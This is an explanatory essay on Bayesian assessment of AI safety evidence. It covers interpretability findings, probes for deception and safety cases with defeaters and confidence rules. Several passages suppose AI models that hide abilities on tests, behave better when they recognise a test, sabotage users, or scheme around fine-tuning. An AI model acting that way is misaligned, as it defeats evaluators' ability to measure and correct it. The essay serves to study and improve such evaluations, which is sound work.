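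The partition-relative measure can also be too cautious. If the evaluators have good evidence that models of this kind almost never hide abilities, the ratio of 1.03 does not reflect it, and a developer could reasonably complain that an improbable rival has cancelled a good result. A more far-fetched rival, that the model has the ability but was bound to fail on exactly these prompts, predicts the failure with certainty and would reduce the ratio to 0.98. An assessor will presumably leave this rival off her list because it is so implausible, but then she is using a rough prior to decide which rivals to include, even though the measure does not require her to give them precise weights.

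A rival that nobody has thought of is a harder problem. Titelbaum (2024) gives the example of general relativity. To calculate how strongly an experimental result supports the theory, a Bayesian may need the probability of that result if the theory is false, but it isn't clear what any particular experiment would show in that case. The calculation is easier when the theory belongs to a short list of alternatives that each make definite predictions.

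The three hypotheses about the failed task look like such a list, since a model either has the ability or lacks it, and either shows it or doesn't. But the failure probabilities rest on assumptions about how each hypothesis would work out in practice. Broken test software, for example, would make even a willing and able model fail. Suppose the assessor reserves a credence of 0.05 for explanations she has overlooked and shrinks her other credences in proportion. She doesn't know how probable a failure would be under an overlooked explanation, so she tries both extremes, 0 and 1.

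| Probability of failing under an overlooked explanation | Credence that the model failed because it lacks the ability | Credence in an overlooked explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.08 |

Not knowing this likelihood therefore has only a limited effect on her credence, if 0.05 was a reasonable amount to reserve. If she should have reserved 0.5, her credence that the model failed because it lacks the ability could be as low as 0.31.

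The partition-relative measure offers no protection here, because it compares a hypothesis only with the rivals on the list. The ratio of 1.03 is the same whether or not the list is complete. The measure's advantage is that the assessor has to publish the list, so a colleague can see that broken software isn't on it. When the colleague adds it, the existing ratios of 9.8 and 1.03 don't change, and he has to calculate only one more. He would have to recalculate the combined ratio of 5.3 with new weights. A Bayesian also has to take credence away from the old hypotheses to give some to the new one. Conditionalisation doesn't determine how much, because it applies only when someone learns that a proposition already under consideration is true.

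How much credence to reserve for an overlooked explanation depends partly on how hard people have looked for one. Sprenger and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Philosophy of Science*, defend the No Alternatives Argument, which holds that scientists' failure to find a feasible alternative to a theory can raise the theory's probability. This works only if the search had a fair chance of success. Suppose a month of searching would find an overlooked explanation, if one exists, with probability 0.6, and an afternoon would find it with probability 0.1. An unsuccessful month would reduce a reserved credence of 0.05 to about 0.02, while an unsuccessful afternoon would reduce it only to about 0.045.

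## Weighing evidence from inside a model

A model that lacks a dangerous ability and a model that hides it can fail the same test in the same way. Their internal computations would presumably differ, so researchers look inside the models to tell them apart. Interpretability evidence is a finding about a model's internal workings offered to support a claim about its behaviour. Much of it comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a neural network has learned.

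A neural network turns inputs into outputs by passing numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Researchers can read and change any of these numbers. Some train a probe, a simple classifier that uses the numbers to predict, for example, whether the model is lying. Others intervene on a group of neurons and see how the answer changes. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, describes a demonstration by the company Goodfire in which a language model answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". After researchers remove 18 chosen neurons, it answers "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers makes little difference.

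The hard part of turning such a finding into a likelihood ratio is usually estimating how probable the finding would be if the claim were false, because interpretability methods can produce convincing findings even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in a brain scanner and found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions. This happened because the analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons. The paper lists several popular interpretability methods that have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing.

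It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised network as a control. This estimates how often the finding would appear if the network had no relevant mechanism, but a claim can also be false in subtler ways. Yavuz found 12 neurons in a small language model that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the answers hardly changed when Yavuz gave the 12 neurons the values they took on questions about other countries. The neurons were supplying a nearly constant signal that every answer needed. The random-neuron control ruled out that any 12 neurons would have this effect, but it couldn't distinguish stored facts from a general-purpose signal, so an assessor relying on it might wrongly conclude that the neurons store facts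 about capitals.

### Two explanations of the same kind of network

Two research teams reached incompatible conclusions about a tiny network, even though its task was fully understood. The task was to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. The network receives two of the 120 permutations of five objects and has to output the single permutation that has the same effect as applying one after the other. There are only 14,400 possible inputs, so researchers can check them all.

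Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that such networks combine permutations by multiplying matrices. Each permutation can be represented by a matrix, and the product of two of these matrices represents the combined permutation. On their account, the network looks up the two matrices, multiplies them, and picks the answer whose matrix matches the product.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup for permutations of five and six objects and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even. They concluded that the neurons track sets of permutations, called cosets, that share a feature, such as having object 5 in first place. Each neuron helps to rule out one such feature of the answer. Five objects and five places give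 25 of these features, which is enough to identify any permutation.

Chughtai and colleagues found that the network's outputs correlated with a quantity that the matrix algorithm would compute, and that the parts they had identified accounted for most of its performance. Stander and colleagues replied that their own explanation predicted the same correlation. If both explanations make an observation about equally probable, its likelihood ratio between them is about 1, even if it looked like strong evidence when only one explanation was being considered. Stander and colleagues also reported observations that the matrix explanation didn't predict. For example, most neurons took nearly the same value for every permutation in a coset.

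In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third explanation. They argued that both earlier teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not hold, and got results in the same direction. The interventions would therefore probably have seemed to support the explanation even if it had been wrong.

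Wu and colleagues tested the explanations with compact proofs. They turned each explanation into a program that uses it to guarantee a minimum accuracy for the network without running every input. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation gives a useless guarantee, such as "at least 0%". The coset explanation gave a useless guarantee for all 100 networks they trained. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, and took about a third of the time needed to check every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these work differently from the explanation.

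Wu and colleagues think that interventions can count strongly against an explanation but only weakly for it, and that compact proofs do the reverse. Likelihood ratios show how this is possible. With invented figures:

| Test | Chance of success if the explanation is right | Chance of success if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio after success | Likelihood ratio after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 0.98 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.07 |
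| Compact proof | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.51 |

A failed intervention counts 15 to 1 against the explanation, but a failed proof counts only about 2 to 1 against it, because the failure may come from a clumsy translation of the explanation into a program. A successful intervention counts 1.4 to 1 in favour of the explanation and a successful proof counts 50 to 1, so a report that says only that an explanation "passed its tests" omits how strong the evidence is.

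Rival explanations can also both be true. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that researchers have found two different circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular computation), known as "clock" and "pizza", working in the same network on a related task. Credences of 0.7 in "it contains a clock circuit" and 0.6 in "it contains a pizza circuit" are therefore coherent, though they would not be if each claim said that the network used only that circuit.

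### How many explanations fit

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data could in principle single out its value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable by the field's own standards. They used networks small enough that they could search all the possible explanations. One had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced this network's behaviour perfectly. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as a series of logical steps, which makes about 45,500 explanations in total. Preferring the simplest explanations did not narrow them down to one.

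A Bayesian would say that the data give all 45,500 explanations the same likelihood, so their relative credences stay the same as in the prior. An assessor who wants to know whether a model will sabotage its user needs only the total credence in the explanations that imply it will. The relative credences might therefore not matter for safety, since many of the explanations differ only in which neurons carry out a step. But explanations that fit equally well so far can imply different behaviour on new inputs, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. If they differ on whether the model will sabotage its user, the assessor's answer depends on her prior, even though she has looked inside the model.

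These were toy networks, and the results may not carry over to language models. Larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem may not arise in larger models, but say that anyone who believes this must show why it would disappear.

By overwriting 12 neurons in each of three small language models, Yavuz reproduced the switch from Scar to Simba as the answer to a riddle, then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In one model, four neurons were enough to switch the answer. Over a set of similar riddles, two groups with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preferred answer in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. These experiments therefore give good support for the claim that certain neurons can change the answer, but often not for the claim that the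 answer depends on those neurons in particular.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked what this would mean for a regulator. The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how they work, and a developer might want to use circuits to do so. Mahale searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to pick the right name to complete a sentence, and varied seven choices an analyst must make. Every option came from published software. About 7,500 combinations of choices produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a standard statement for the documentation.

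Two combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41% of the combinations, attributed the behaviour to the model's early layers, and the next, produced by 28%, attributed it to the late layers. Part of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit, but analysts who considered only circuits of the same size, and reported only the layers, would still disagree 27% of the time. Circuits of a given size did agree more often than random ones, so they contained some information. Mahale proposes that a statement be considered fit to file only if at least 80% of the defensible combinations produce it, or 95% under the strictest version. The study covers one old model and one task.

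The 41% measures agreement between analyses, not the probability that the early layers are responsible. An assessor could read it as a credence only by trusting all the combinations equally. More than half of the combinations that produced a circuit used the same one of four evaluation metrics, simply because that metric rarely rejected a circuit. Mahale's figure is more useful as a warning that an analyst could have reported either early or late layers without doing anything unusual.

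A network may have a correct explanation even if the evidence doesn't single one out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that a network has a unique ideal explanation, and that a proposed explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations can't be unique, because they depend on how much detail the interpreter leaves out. The two views can be reconciled if there is one full account of what a network does and many correct summaries of it. Even then, the evidence might not single out the full account.

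### Four kinds of explanatory virtue

When several explanations fit, researchers need some other reason to prefer one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the dispute over permutations to motivate a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true. They take these virtues from four traditions in the philosophy of science. In what follows, E stands for the explanation, x for the data it was built to explain, and B for background knowledge.

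| Tradition | Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Accuracy | p(x \| E) |
| Bayesian | Precision | The expected value of log p(x \| E) if E is true |
| Bayesian | Prior | p(E \| B) |
| Bayesian | Co-explanation | log of p(x \| E) divided by the product of p(xᵢ \| E) for the separate data points xᵢ |
| Kuhnian | Fruitfulness | p(new data \| E) |
| Kuhnian | Consistency | E does not contradict itself |
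| Kuhnian | Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates E |
| Deutschian | Falsifiability | E makes testable predictions |
| Deutschian | Hard to vary | E is a local maximum of log p(x \| E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | E appeals to general laws |

The names come from Thomas Kuhn, who listed values that guide scientists' choice between theories, and David Deutsch, a physicist who argues that a good explanation is one whose details can't be changed without spoiling it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider an explanation only if it is falsifiable and describes a chain of causes. Among those, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

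Ayonrinde and Jaburi then apply the list to the field's main methods. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal numbers as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, each ideally standing for one concept. They say that researchers judge the results mainly on accuracy and simplicity, and worry that the explanations are too easy to vary. Some features have little effect on what the model does, and researchers often enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit analysis does well at identifying causes and on falsifiability and accuracy, but badly on co-explanation and general laws, because researchers tend to study one circuit at a time. Compact proofs do best, since they directly reward explanations that are both accurate and simple, and generally require a causal explanation to give a useful guarantee. But nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees for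 much larger models.

These verdicts grade methods as roughly good, moderate or poor. They can help a researcher choose a method, but an assessor can't work out from them how much to raise her credence when a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that seems to represent deception. She needs to know how often such features appear in honest models to do that.

### Is the hard-to-vary score an alternative to Bayes?

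Most of the formulas in the table are ordinary probabilities or logarithms of them. The hard-to-vary score looks like the exception, since it subtracts a complexity and makes no mention of a prior. Taking logarithms of Bayes' theorem gives:

log p(E | x) = log p(x | E) + log p(E) − log p(x)

The last term is the same for every explanation, so it can't affect the ranking. Now suppose the prior falls exponentially with complexity. With base-2 logarithms this means that each extra unit of complexity halves the prior, so log p(E) equals −k(E) plus a constant. Then:

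log p(E | x) = log p(x | E) − k(E) + a constant

The right-hand side is the hard-to-vary score plus a constant, so anyone who ranks explanations by the score ranks them as a Bayesian with that prior would. Such a prior exists for any finite list of explanations but may not exist for an infinite one. For example, if infinitely many explanations each posit a single entity, no prior can give them all the same positive probability.

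One part of the definition does differ from a posterior probability. An explanation counts as hard to vary if it scores at least as well as its neighbours, which are the explanations produced by making small edits to it. An explanation with a score of −20 whose neighbours all score −21 would qualify, even if a completely different explanation scored −10, making it about a thousand times as probable. The definition is also weaker than Deutsch's idea. His example of an easily varied explanation is a Greek myth in which winter comes because a goddess misses her daughter. Replacing her with another goddess changes neither the predictions nor the complexity, so both versions get the same score. Under the definition, an explanation can still count as hard to vary when it ties with a neighbour, but Deutsch objects to explanations whose details can be swapped this freely.

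The score has a context-dependent parameter, the complexity measure k, and choosing it amounts to choosing a prior. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different kinds of simplicity can rank explanations differently. Suppose a model behaves unusually well on certain prompts, and two explanations fit the data equally well:

- Explanation A says that the model has two complicated features, one of which represents "this is a test".
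- Explanation B says that it has five simple features, each of which responds to a word that happens to be common in test prompts.

| | A: recognises tests | B: responds to words |
|---|---|---|
| log₂ p(x \| E) | −4 | −4 |
| Number of features | 2 | 5 |
| Description length, in bits | 14 | 10 |
| Score, counting features | −6 | −9 |
| Score, counting bits | −18 | −14 |

If complexity is the number of features, A is ahead by 3 points, so it is 2³ = 8 times as probable as B. If complexity is description length, B is ahead by 4 points and is 16 times as probable as A. If A and B are the only explanations, the same data give the assessor a credence of 89% that the model recognises tests under the first measure and 6% under the second.

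The result depends even on the units. If she measured the descriptions in bytes, which are eight bits each, B's lead would shrink from 4 points to 0.5, making B only 1.4 times as probable as A. Bits go naturally with base-2 logarithms, so she has a reason to use them if she has chosen description length. The formula gives her no similar reason to halve a prior for one extra feature.

This is a practical problem for sparse autoencoders, where researchers have usually measured an explanation's complexity by counting active features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length instead gave a principled way to choose the dictionary size and made the explanation unique. That may well be progress, but if a new complexity measure makes an explanation unique, the result depends partly on the measure, and a reader who would have chosen a different measure need not accept it.

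An assessor who scores the virtues separately could also count simplicity more than once, because the prior may already favour simple explanations, the hard-to-vary score penalises complexity, and simplicity has its own entry in the table. If the assessor measures complexity in bits and subtracts it twice instead of once, B's advantage over A rises from 16:1 to 256:1 without any new evidence.

The best remedy is new data that the two explanations predict differently, which is also what the criterion of fruitfulness favours. The assessor could write test prompts that avoid the five words. Suppose the model has a 0.9 chance of behaving unusually well on such a prompt if A is true, and a 0.1 chance if B is true. If it does so on two prompts, and the results are independent given either explanation, the likelihood ratio is 81 in favour of A. Her credence in A is then 99.8% if she counts features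 and 84% if she counts bits, so the choice of measure now matters much less.

### Two probes that agree

Pieces of evidence are often not independent, though it is easy to assume they are. Suppose an assessor has two probes for deception. Each raises an alarm for 90% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, so a single alarm multiplies the odds that a model is deceptive by 9. She puts those odds at 1 to 99 for a new model before running the probes, and then both raise an alarm.

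If the probes err independently, she can multiply the ratios. The odds become 81 to 99, and her credence that the model is deceptive is 45%. If the second probe always repeats the first, it adds no evidence, so the odds are 9 to 99 and her credence is 8%.

Most real pairs of probes will be somewhere in between. The researchers may have trained both on the same examples, or both may respond to text *about* lying. Here is her credence if the second probe copies the first some of the time and is otherwise independent:

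| How often the second probe copies the first | Likelihood ratio for two alarms | Credence that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 | 45% |
| 10% of the time | 43 | 30% |
| Half the time | 16 | 14% |
| Always | 9 | 8% |

A little copying has a large effect because two independent probes would both give a false alarm for only 1% of honest models. If one probe copies the other 10% of the time, that rate nearly doubles, to 1.9%, while the rate at which both detect a deceptive model hardly changes.

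Co-explanation can correct for this, but only if the assessor calculates it for both hypotheses. Suppose the second probe always copies the first. For "deceptive", the two alarms have a joint probability of 0.9, compared with 0.81 if they were independent, so co-explanation is ln(0.9/0.81), or 0.11. For "honest", it is ln(0.1/0.01), or 2.30. The difference of 2.20 in favour of "honest" is exactly ln 9, which cancels the second alarm's support for "deceptive". An assessor who credited "deceptive" with explaining both alarms together, without checking how well "honest" did so, would draw the wrong conclusion.

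The assessor can measure the overlap if she has models she knows are honest. Among 1,000 of them, independent probes would both raise a false alarm on about 10, and identical probes on about 100. It is hard to know that a model is honest, so she would probably have to use models that researchers had trained to be honest or deceptive, and hope that deception looks the same in models that learned it some other way.

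Evidence from inside a model can also overlap with evidence from its behaviour. In the sabotage test, safe models pass with probability 0.95 and unsafe ones with probability 0.30 overall. A third of the unsafe models are test-aware rather than clumsy, and these pass with probability 0.80. Suppose the assessor adds a probe that triggers for 10% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, and a new model passes the test without triggering the probe.

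| Which unsafe models the probe misses | Chance that an unsafe model passes both checks | Likelihood ratio for "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of each kind | 0.03 | 28.5 |
| 30% of test-aware models, no clumsy ones | 0.08 | 10.7 |

The probe has the same overall error rate in both rows, but in the second, all its mistakes are on models that also fool the test. If the assessor starts with a credence of 0.8 that the model is safe, the chance that it is unsafe falls to 0.9% in the first row and 2.3% in the second. A probe that misses more unsafe models overall could be more useful to her if it catches the ones that fool the test.

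## Combining evidence and doubts in a safety case

A safety case is a single argument that a model is acceptably safe to deploy, based on all the developer's findings together rather than on one probe or one failed task. Engineers in other industries use such arguments because testing alone can't show that the worst failures are rare enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, give the example of airliners, where a catastrophic failure must happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and engineers know nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is only about 50%. Meeting the standard by testing alone would therefore take more than 100,000 years. Engineers who are already 95% confident that the system has no critical faults can expect about 10 × n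 more hours without failure, but they need an argument to justify that confidence.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "deploying this model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", and divides it into subclaims until it reaches claims that evidence can support directly. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of an "inability" argument, which tries to show that a model lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that nobody has invented yet. The argument therefore includes a claim that the company could detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rests on three subclaims:

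- Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day.
- Staff update the safety case within five days of detection.
- The company takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

The stages add up to seven days only if each begins as soon as the last one ends. Safety engineers call such a condition a side-claim. The evidence for the third subclaim is a successful test of the emergency protocol, with the side-claim that the test resembled real conditions.

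A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. It can be evidence that a claim is false, a flaw in the evidence for it, or a gap between the evidence and the claim. For example, executives might not follow the protocol if shutting down the model would cost the company a lot of money. The test result would still be genuine, but it wouldn't show what the company would do in an emergency.

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposed a method for building and judging safety cases. Each step should be deductive, meaning that the subclaims and side-claims together guarantee the claim above them. Assessors weigh each piece of evidence and accept the claim it supports if the weight passes a threshold. They also search for defeaters. A defeater that they have confirmed, or have not yet investigated, leaves the claim it affects and every claim above it "unsupported". An unsupported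 claim may still be true. For example, a company with a bad protocol might still act in time. A doubt that nobody can remove may stay in the case only if its risk is small enough to accept.

Some engineers instead count defeaters, which are doubts about the argument. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score called a "Baconian probability", in which 7|8 means that the developer has resolved seven of eight defeaters. The score isn't a probability, so it can't violate the probability axioms, but a developer could raise it by listing trivial doubts and resolving them.

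Barrett and colleagues leave open whether refuting a defeater should only restore the original confidence in a claim or raise it further. If the assessor had already allowed for the doubt, her existing credences determine the answer. Suppose her credence is 0.2 that the defeater is real, and her credence in the claim is 0.6 if it is and 0.95 if it isn't. Her overall credence in the claim is then 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.88, and refuting the defeater raises it to 0.95. If nobody had thought of the defeater before, she has no such credences, and conditionalisation doesn't determine what her new credence in the claim should be.

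### Weighing each piece of evidence

Assurance 2.0 uses confirmation measures to weigh evidence, since a claim can be probable after the evidence only because it was probable before. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether a system has passed each test. Engineers validated the oracle thoroughly on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed. The evidence is no more likely if the oracle handles the new requirements correctly than if it doesn't, so it has zero weight. An assessor can see this without numbers, and in 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommended ratings of low, medium or high.

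Barrett and colleagues mention Keynes's measure, which is the logarithm of the ratio measure, and Eells's, which is the difference measure. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest turning verbal judgements into numbers, with "neutral" as 0.5, "confident" as 0.9 and "very confident" as 0.99. The table uses those values and base-10 logarithms, and includes the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a third measure.

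| Change in judgement | Keynes | Eells | Log likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to confident | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Confident to very confident | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1.04 |

The second row has the higher likelihood ratio but by far the lower Keynes score, although Bloomfield and Rushby expect all the measures to agree when the evidence is strong. This matters in safety cases, where many claims are fairly probable from the start. If an assessor required a Keynes score of 0.2, she could never accept a claim that started with a probability above 0.63, even if the evidence proved it, because no probability can rise above 1.

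Barrett and colleagues also report that all the measures can be written as functions of p(h | e) and p(h) alone. This is true of the measures in the table, but not of p(e | h) − p(e | not h), another measure in the literature:

p(e | h) − p(e | not h) = p(e) × [p(h | e) − p(h)] / [p(h) × (1 − p(h))]

Suppose two test results each raise an assessor's credence from 0.5 to 0.9, but the assessor gave the first result a probability of 0.5 beforehand and the second 0.05. This measure gives 0.8 for the first and 0.08 for the second. Bloomfield and Rushby wrote only that the measures "generally" have this property, and named one of Carnap's as an exception. They avoid such measures because irrelevant evidence can change the score. For example, adding "and a coin landed heads" to either result would halve its score. The mistake therefore doesn't affect Barrett and colleagues' later calculations, but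 it would mislead someone choosing a measure from the whole literature.

### Why probabilities take over

Once assessors have accepted the evidence, Assurance 2.0 stops using the support scores and passes p(h | e), the probability of a claim given the evidence, up the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby make this switch because they want a measure of confidence in each claim at this stage.

The switch also has a logical reason, which one of their examples illustrates. Learning that a card is an ace raises the probability that it is the ace of hearts from 1/52 to 1/4. "Ace of hearts" entails "red", but "red" gains no support, because its probability stays at 1/2. A safety case works by entailment, so if assessors passed support scores upward, they could credit the top claim with support that the evidence doesn't give it. Probabilities don't have this problem, because a claim is always at least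 as probable as anything that entails it.

Thresholds alone would not be enough either. Suppose a case needs 100 independent claims to be true, which together entail the top claim, and assessors accept each one at a probability of 0.99. Each acceptance looks reasonable, but the probability that all 100 are true is only 0.37. Philosophers call this kind of problem the lottery paradox, and assessors can detect it by propagating probabilities up to the top claim.

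### Two ways to add up doubts

Barrett and colleagues used two rules that Assurance 2.0 offered at the time. The product rule multiplies the probabilities of all the components that a claim needs. The sum of doubts subtracts each component's probability from 1, adds up the results, and subtracts the total from 1.

For the seven-day claim, they use illustrative probabilities for the three subclaims, which come to 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 with side-claims included. Their product is about 0.22. The doubts add up to 1.15, and subtracting this from 1 gives −0.15, which they round up to 0.

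They then asked what it would take to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. It has seven components: three pieces of evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that the stages follow one another without delay. If all seven have the same probability p, then:

- By the product rule, p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.9927. As a check, 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.
- By the sum of doubts, 1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p = 0.9929. As a check, 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

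Each component therefore needs a probability of about 99.3%. The rules give nearly the same result because small doubts rarely coincide if they are independent. A case with 70 components would need about 99.93% for each.

The product rule assumes that the components are independent, or that each probability already takes the other components as given. The sum of doubts needs neither assumption, although Barrett and colleagues think it requires independence. Whatever the relationship between the components, the chance that at least one is false can't exceed the sum of their separate chances of being false. It equals the sum if no two components can be false together, which is different from independence. If all seven components failed together or not at all, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.993. Subtracting the sum of doubts from 1 therefore gives a safe lower limit on that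 probability, even for an assessor who doesn't know whether the same tired team is responsible for all three stages.

Even so, 0.22 is only a lower limit on the probability of the seven-day claim, so it doesn't mean that the company would probably miss the deadline. The components guarantee the claim, but the claim could be true without them. If detection took two days and the update only four, the company could still finish on time. Barrett and colleagues treat the components as necessary as well as sufficient, which turns the lower limit into an estimate.

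### Choosing a rule to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. Both rules make confidence fall as a case becomes more thorough, because every extra component adds doubt. They now choose a rule according to how the subclaims support the claim above. Here are their results for three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

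| How the subclaims support the claim | Rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, dependence unknown | Sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
| One removes every doubt that the others remove | Highest | 0.90 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | Product of doubts | 0.997 |

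The rule is another context-dependent parameter, and changing it here reduces the remaining doubt from 45% to 0.3%. An assessor has less freedom than the table suggests, because the content of the argument should determine the rule. For the seven-day claim, Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the product was right after all. Each subclaim assumes that the earlier stages succeeded, so multiplying their probabilities is exact and doesn't require independence. Unlike the first two rules, the average gives the probability that the system copes with whichever hazard arises. The product gives the probability that it would cope with all of them.

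The product of doubts can give too much confidence. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing makes an assessor 95% confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis (checking the code without running it) makes her 90% confident. The doubts are 0.05 and 0.10, so the combined doubt is 0.005 and the confidence is 99.5%. Lohn's two experts produced a Belief of 0.32 by the same calculation, which is right if each percentage is the probability that one method settles the question by itself. But Bloomfield and Rushby use p(h | e), which includes whatever confidence the assessor had before seeing any evidence. If the two results are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false, Bayes' theorem gives:

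| Credence before either result | Credence after both |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 97.7% |
| 90% | 95% |

In the last row, static analysis added nothing, since the assessor was already 90% confident. Its confirmation score would be zero, so the first stage of Assurance 2.0 should reject it. In the middle row, both results qualify as evidence, but the rule then counts her starting confidence twice. When several pieces of evidence support the same claim, assessors should therefore keep and combine the likelihood ratios instead of discarding the support scores once they have accepted the evidence.

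Many specialists distrust all such calculations. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined 12 earlier methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby report that each could give implausible results when its creators' own examples were slightly changed. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby thought the absolute values meant little and used the calculations mainly to compare arguments or find weak points, which is sensible but gives no reason to treat 95% as a pass mark.

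### Fifty experts from one model

Someone still has to supply probabilities for the argument's lowest-level claims. Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and estimate again. Their 50 experts were all copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024, prompted to play 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. The procedure stopped when the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final answer gave more weight to experts whose estimates had changed less between rounds.

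Barrett and colleagues tested the procedure on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all resolved after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than the human forecasters' and better calibrated on these questions, even though the humans sometimes had over six months of extra news. The panel also seemed more likely to be wrong on questions where its members disagreed more, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

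The panel then estimated how likely eight defeaters of the cyber argument were to be real. It put seven at between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that models scheme and get round fine-tuning, at 19%. These estimates imply at most a 27% chance that none of the defeaters is real, even if they overlap as much as possible. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to fix or reduce most of these problems, so the estimates apply to an unfinished case.

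The validation supports using such a panel for ordinary forecasts more than for safety cases. The Metaculus questions had clear answers within a year or so, but it is hard to say what would settle whether "developers are disincentivized from shutdowns". Fifty copies of one model will also share most of its mistakes. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times for each defeater, the answers had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points. That is repeatable enough for most purposes, but it doesn't show that the panel could tell a component at 99.3% from one at 95%. A newer model might forecast better, but assessors would need hundreds of settled questions about similar components to know whether its 99.3% was accurate.

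### When the argument is wrong

Some safety cases put a probability inside the top claim, such as "the chance of a mass-casualty attack is below one in a million". The assessor's confidence in the argument for that claim is a separate number. In a 2010 paper, *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out that if a calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter far more than the result. By the probability axioms:

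p(harm) = p(harm | argument sound) × p(sound) + p(harm | argument flawed) × p(flawed)

Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. The assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be 1% if it were. Then:

p(harm) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

The risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the developer's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Refining the calculation until it gave one in a billion would reduce the total by only about 1%, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it. At the 95% confidence that Barrett and colleagues used as a target, the same assumptions give a risk of about one in 2,000.

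The correction depends on how dangerous the system would be if the argument failed, which the assessor can't determine from the argument itself. If she thinks the risk would then be only one in 100,000, the total is about 1.1 in a million and the developer's figure hardly changes. An estimate that low could be reasonable if the model were weak or had few users. For a new and much more capable model, she may have no good estimate, and should then show how the total changes across the values she considers reasonable.

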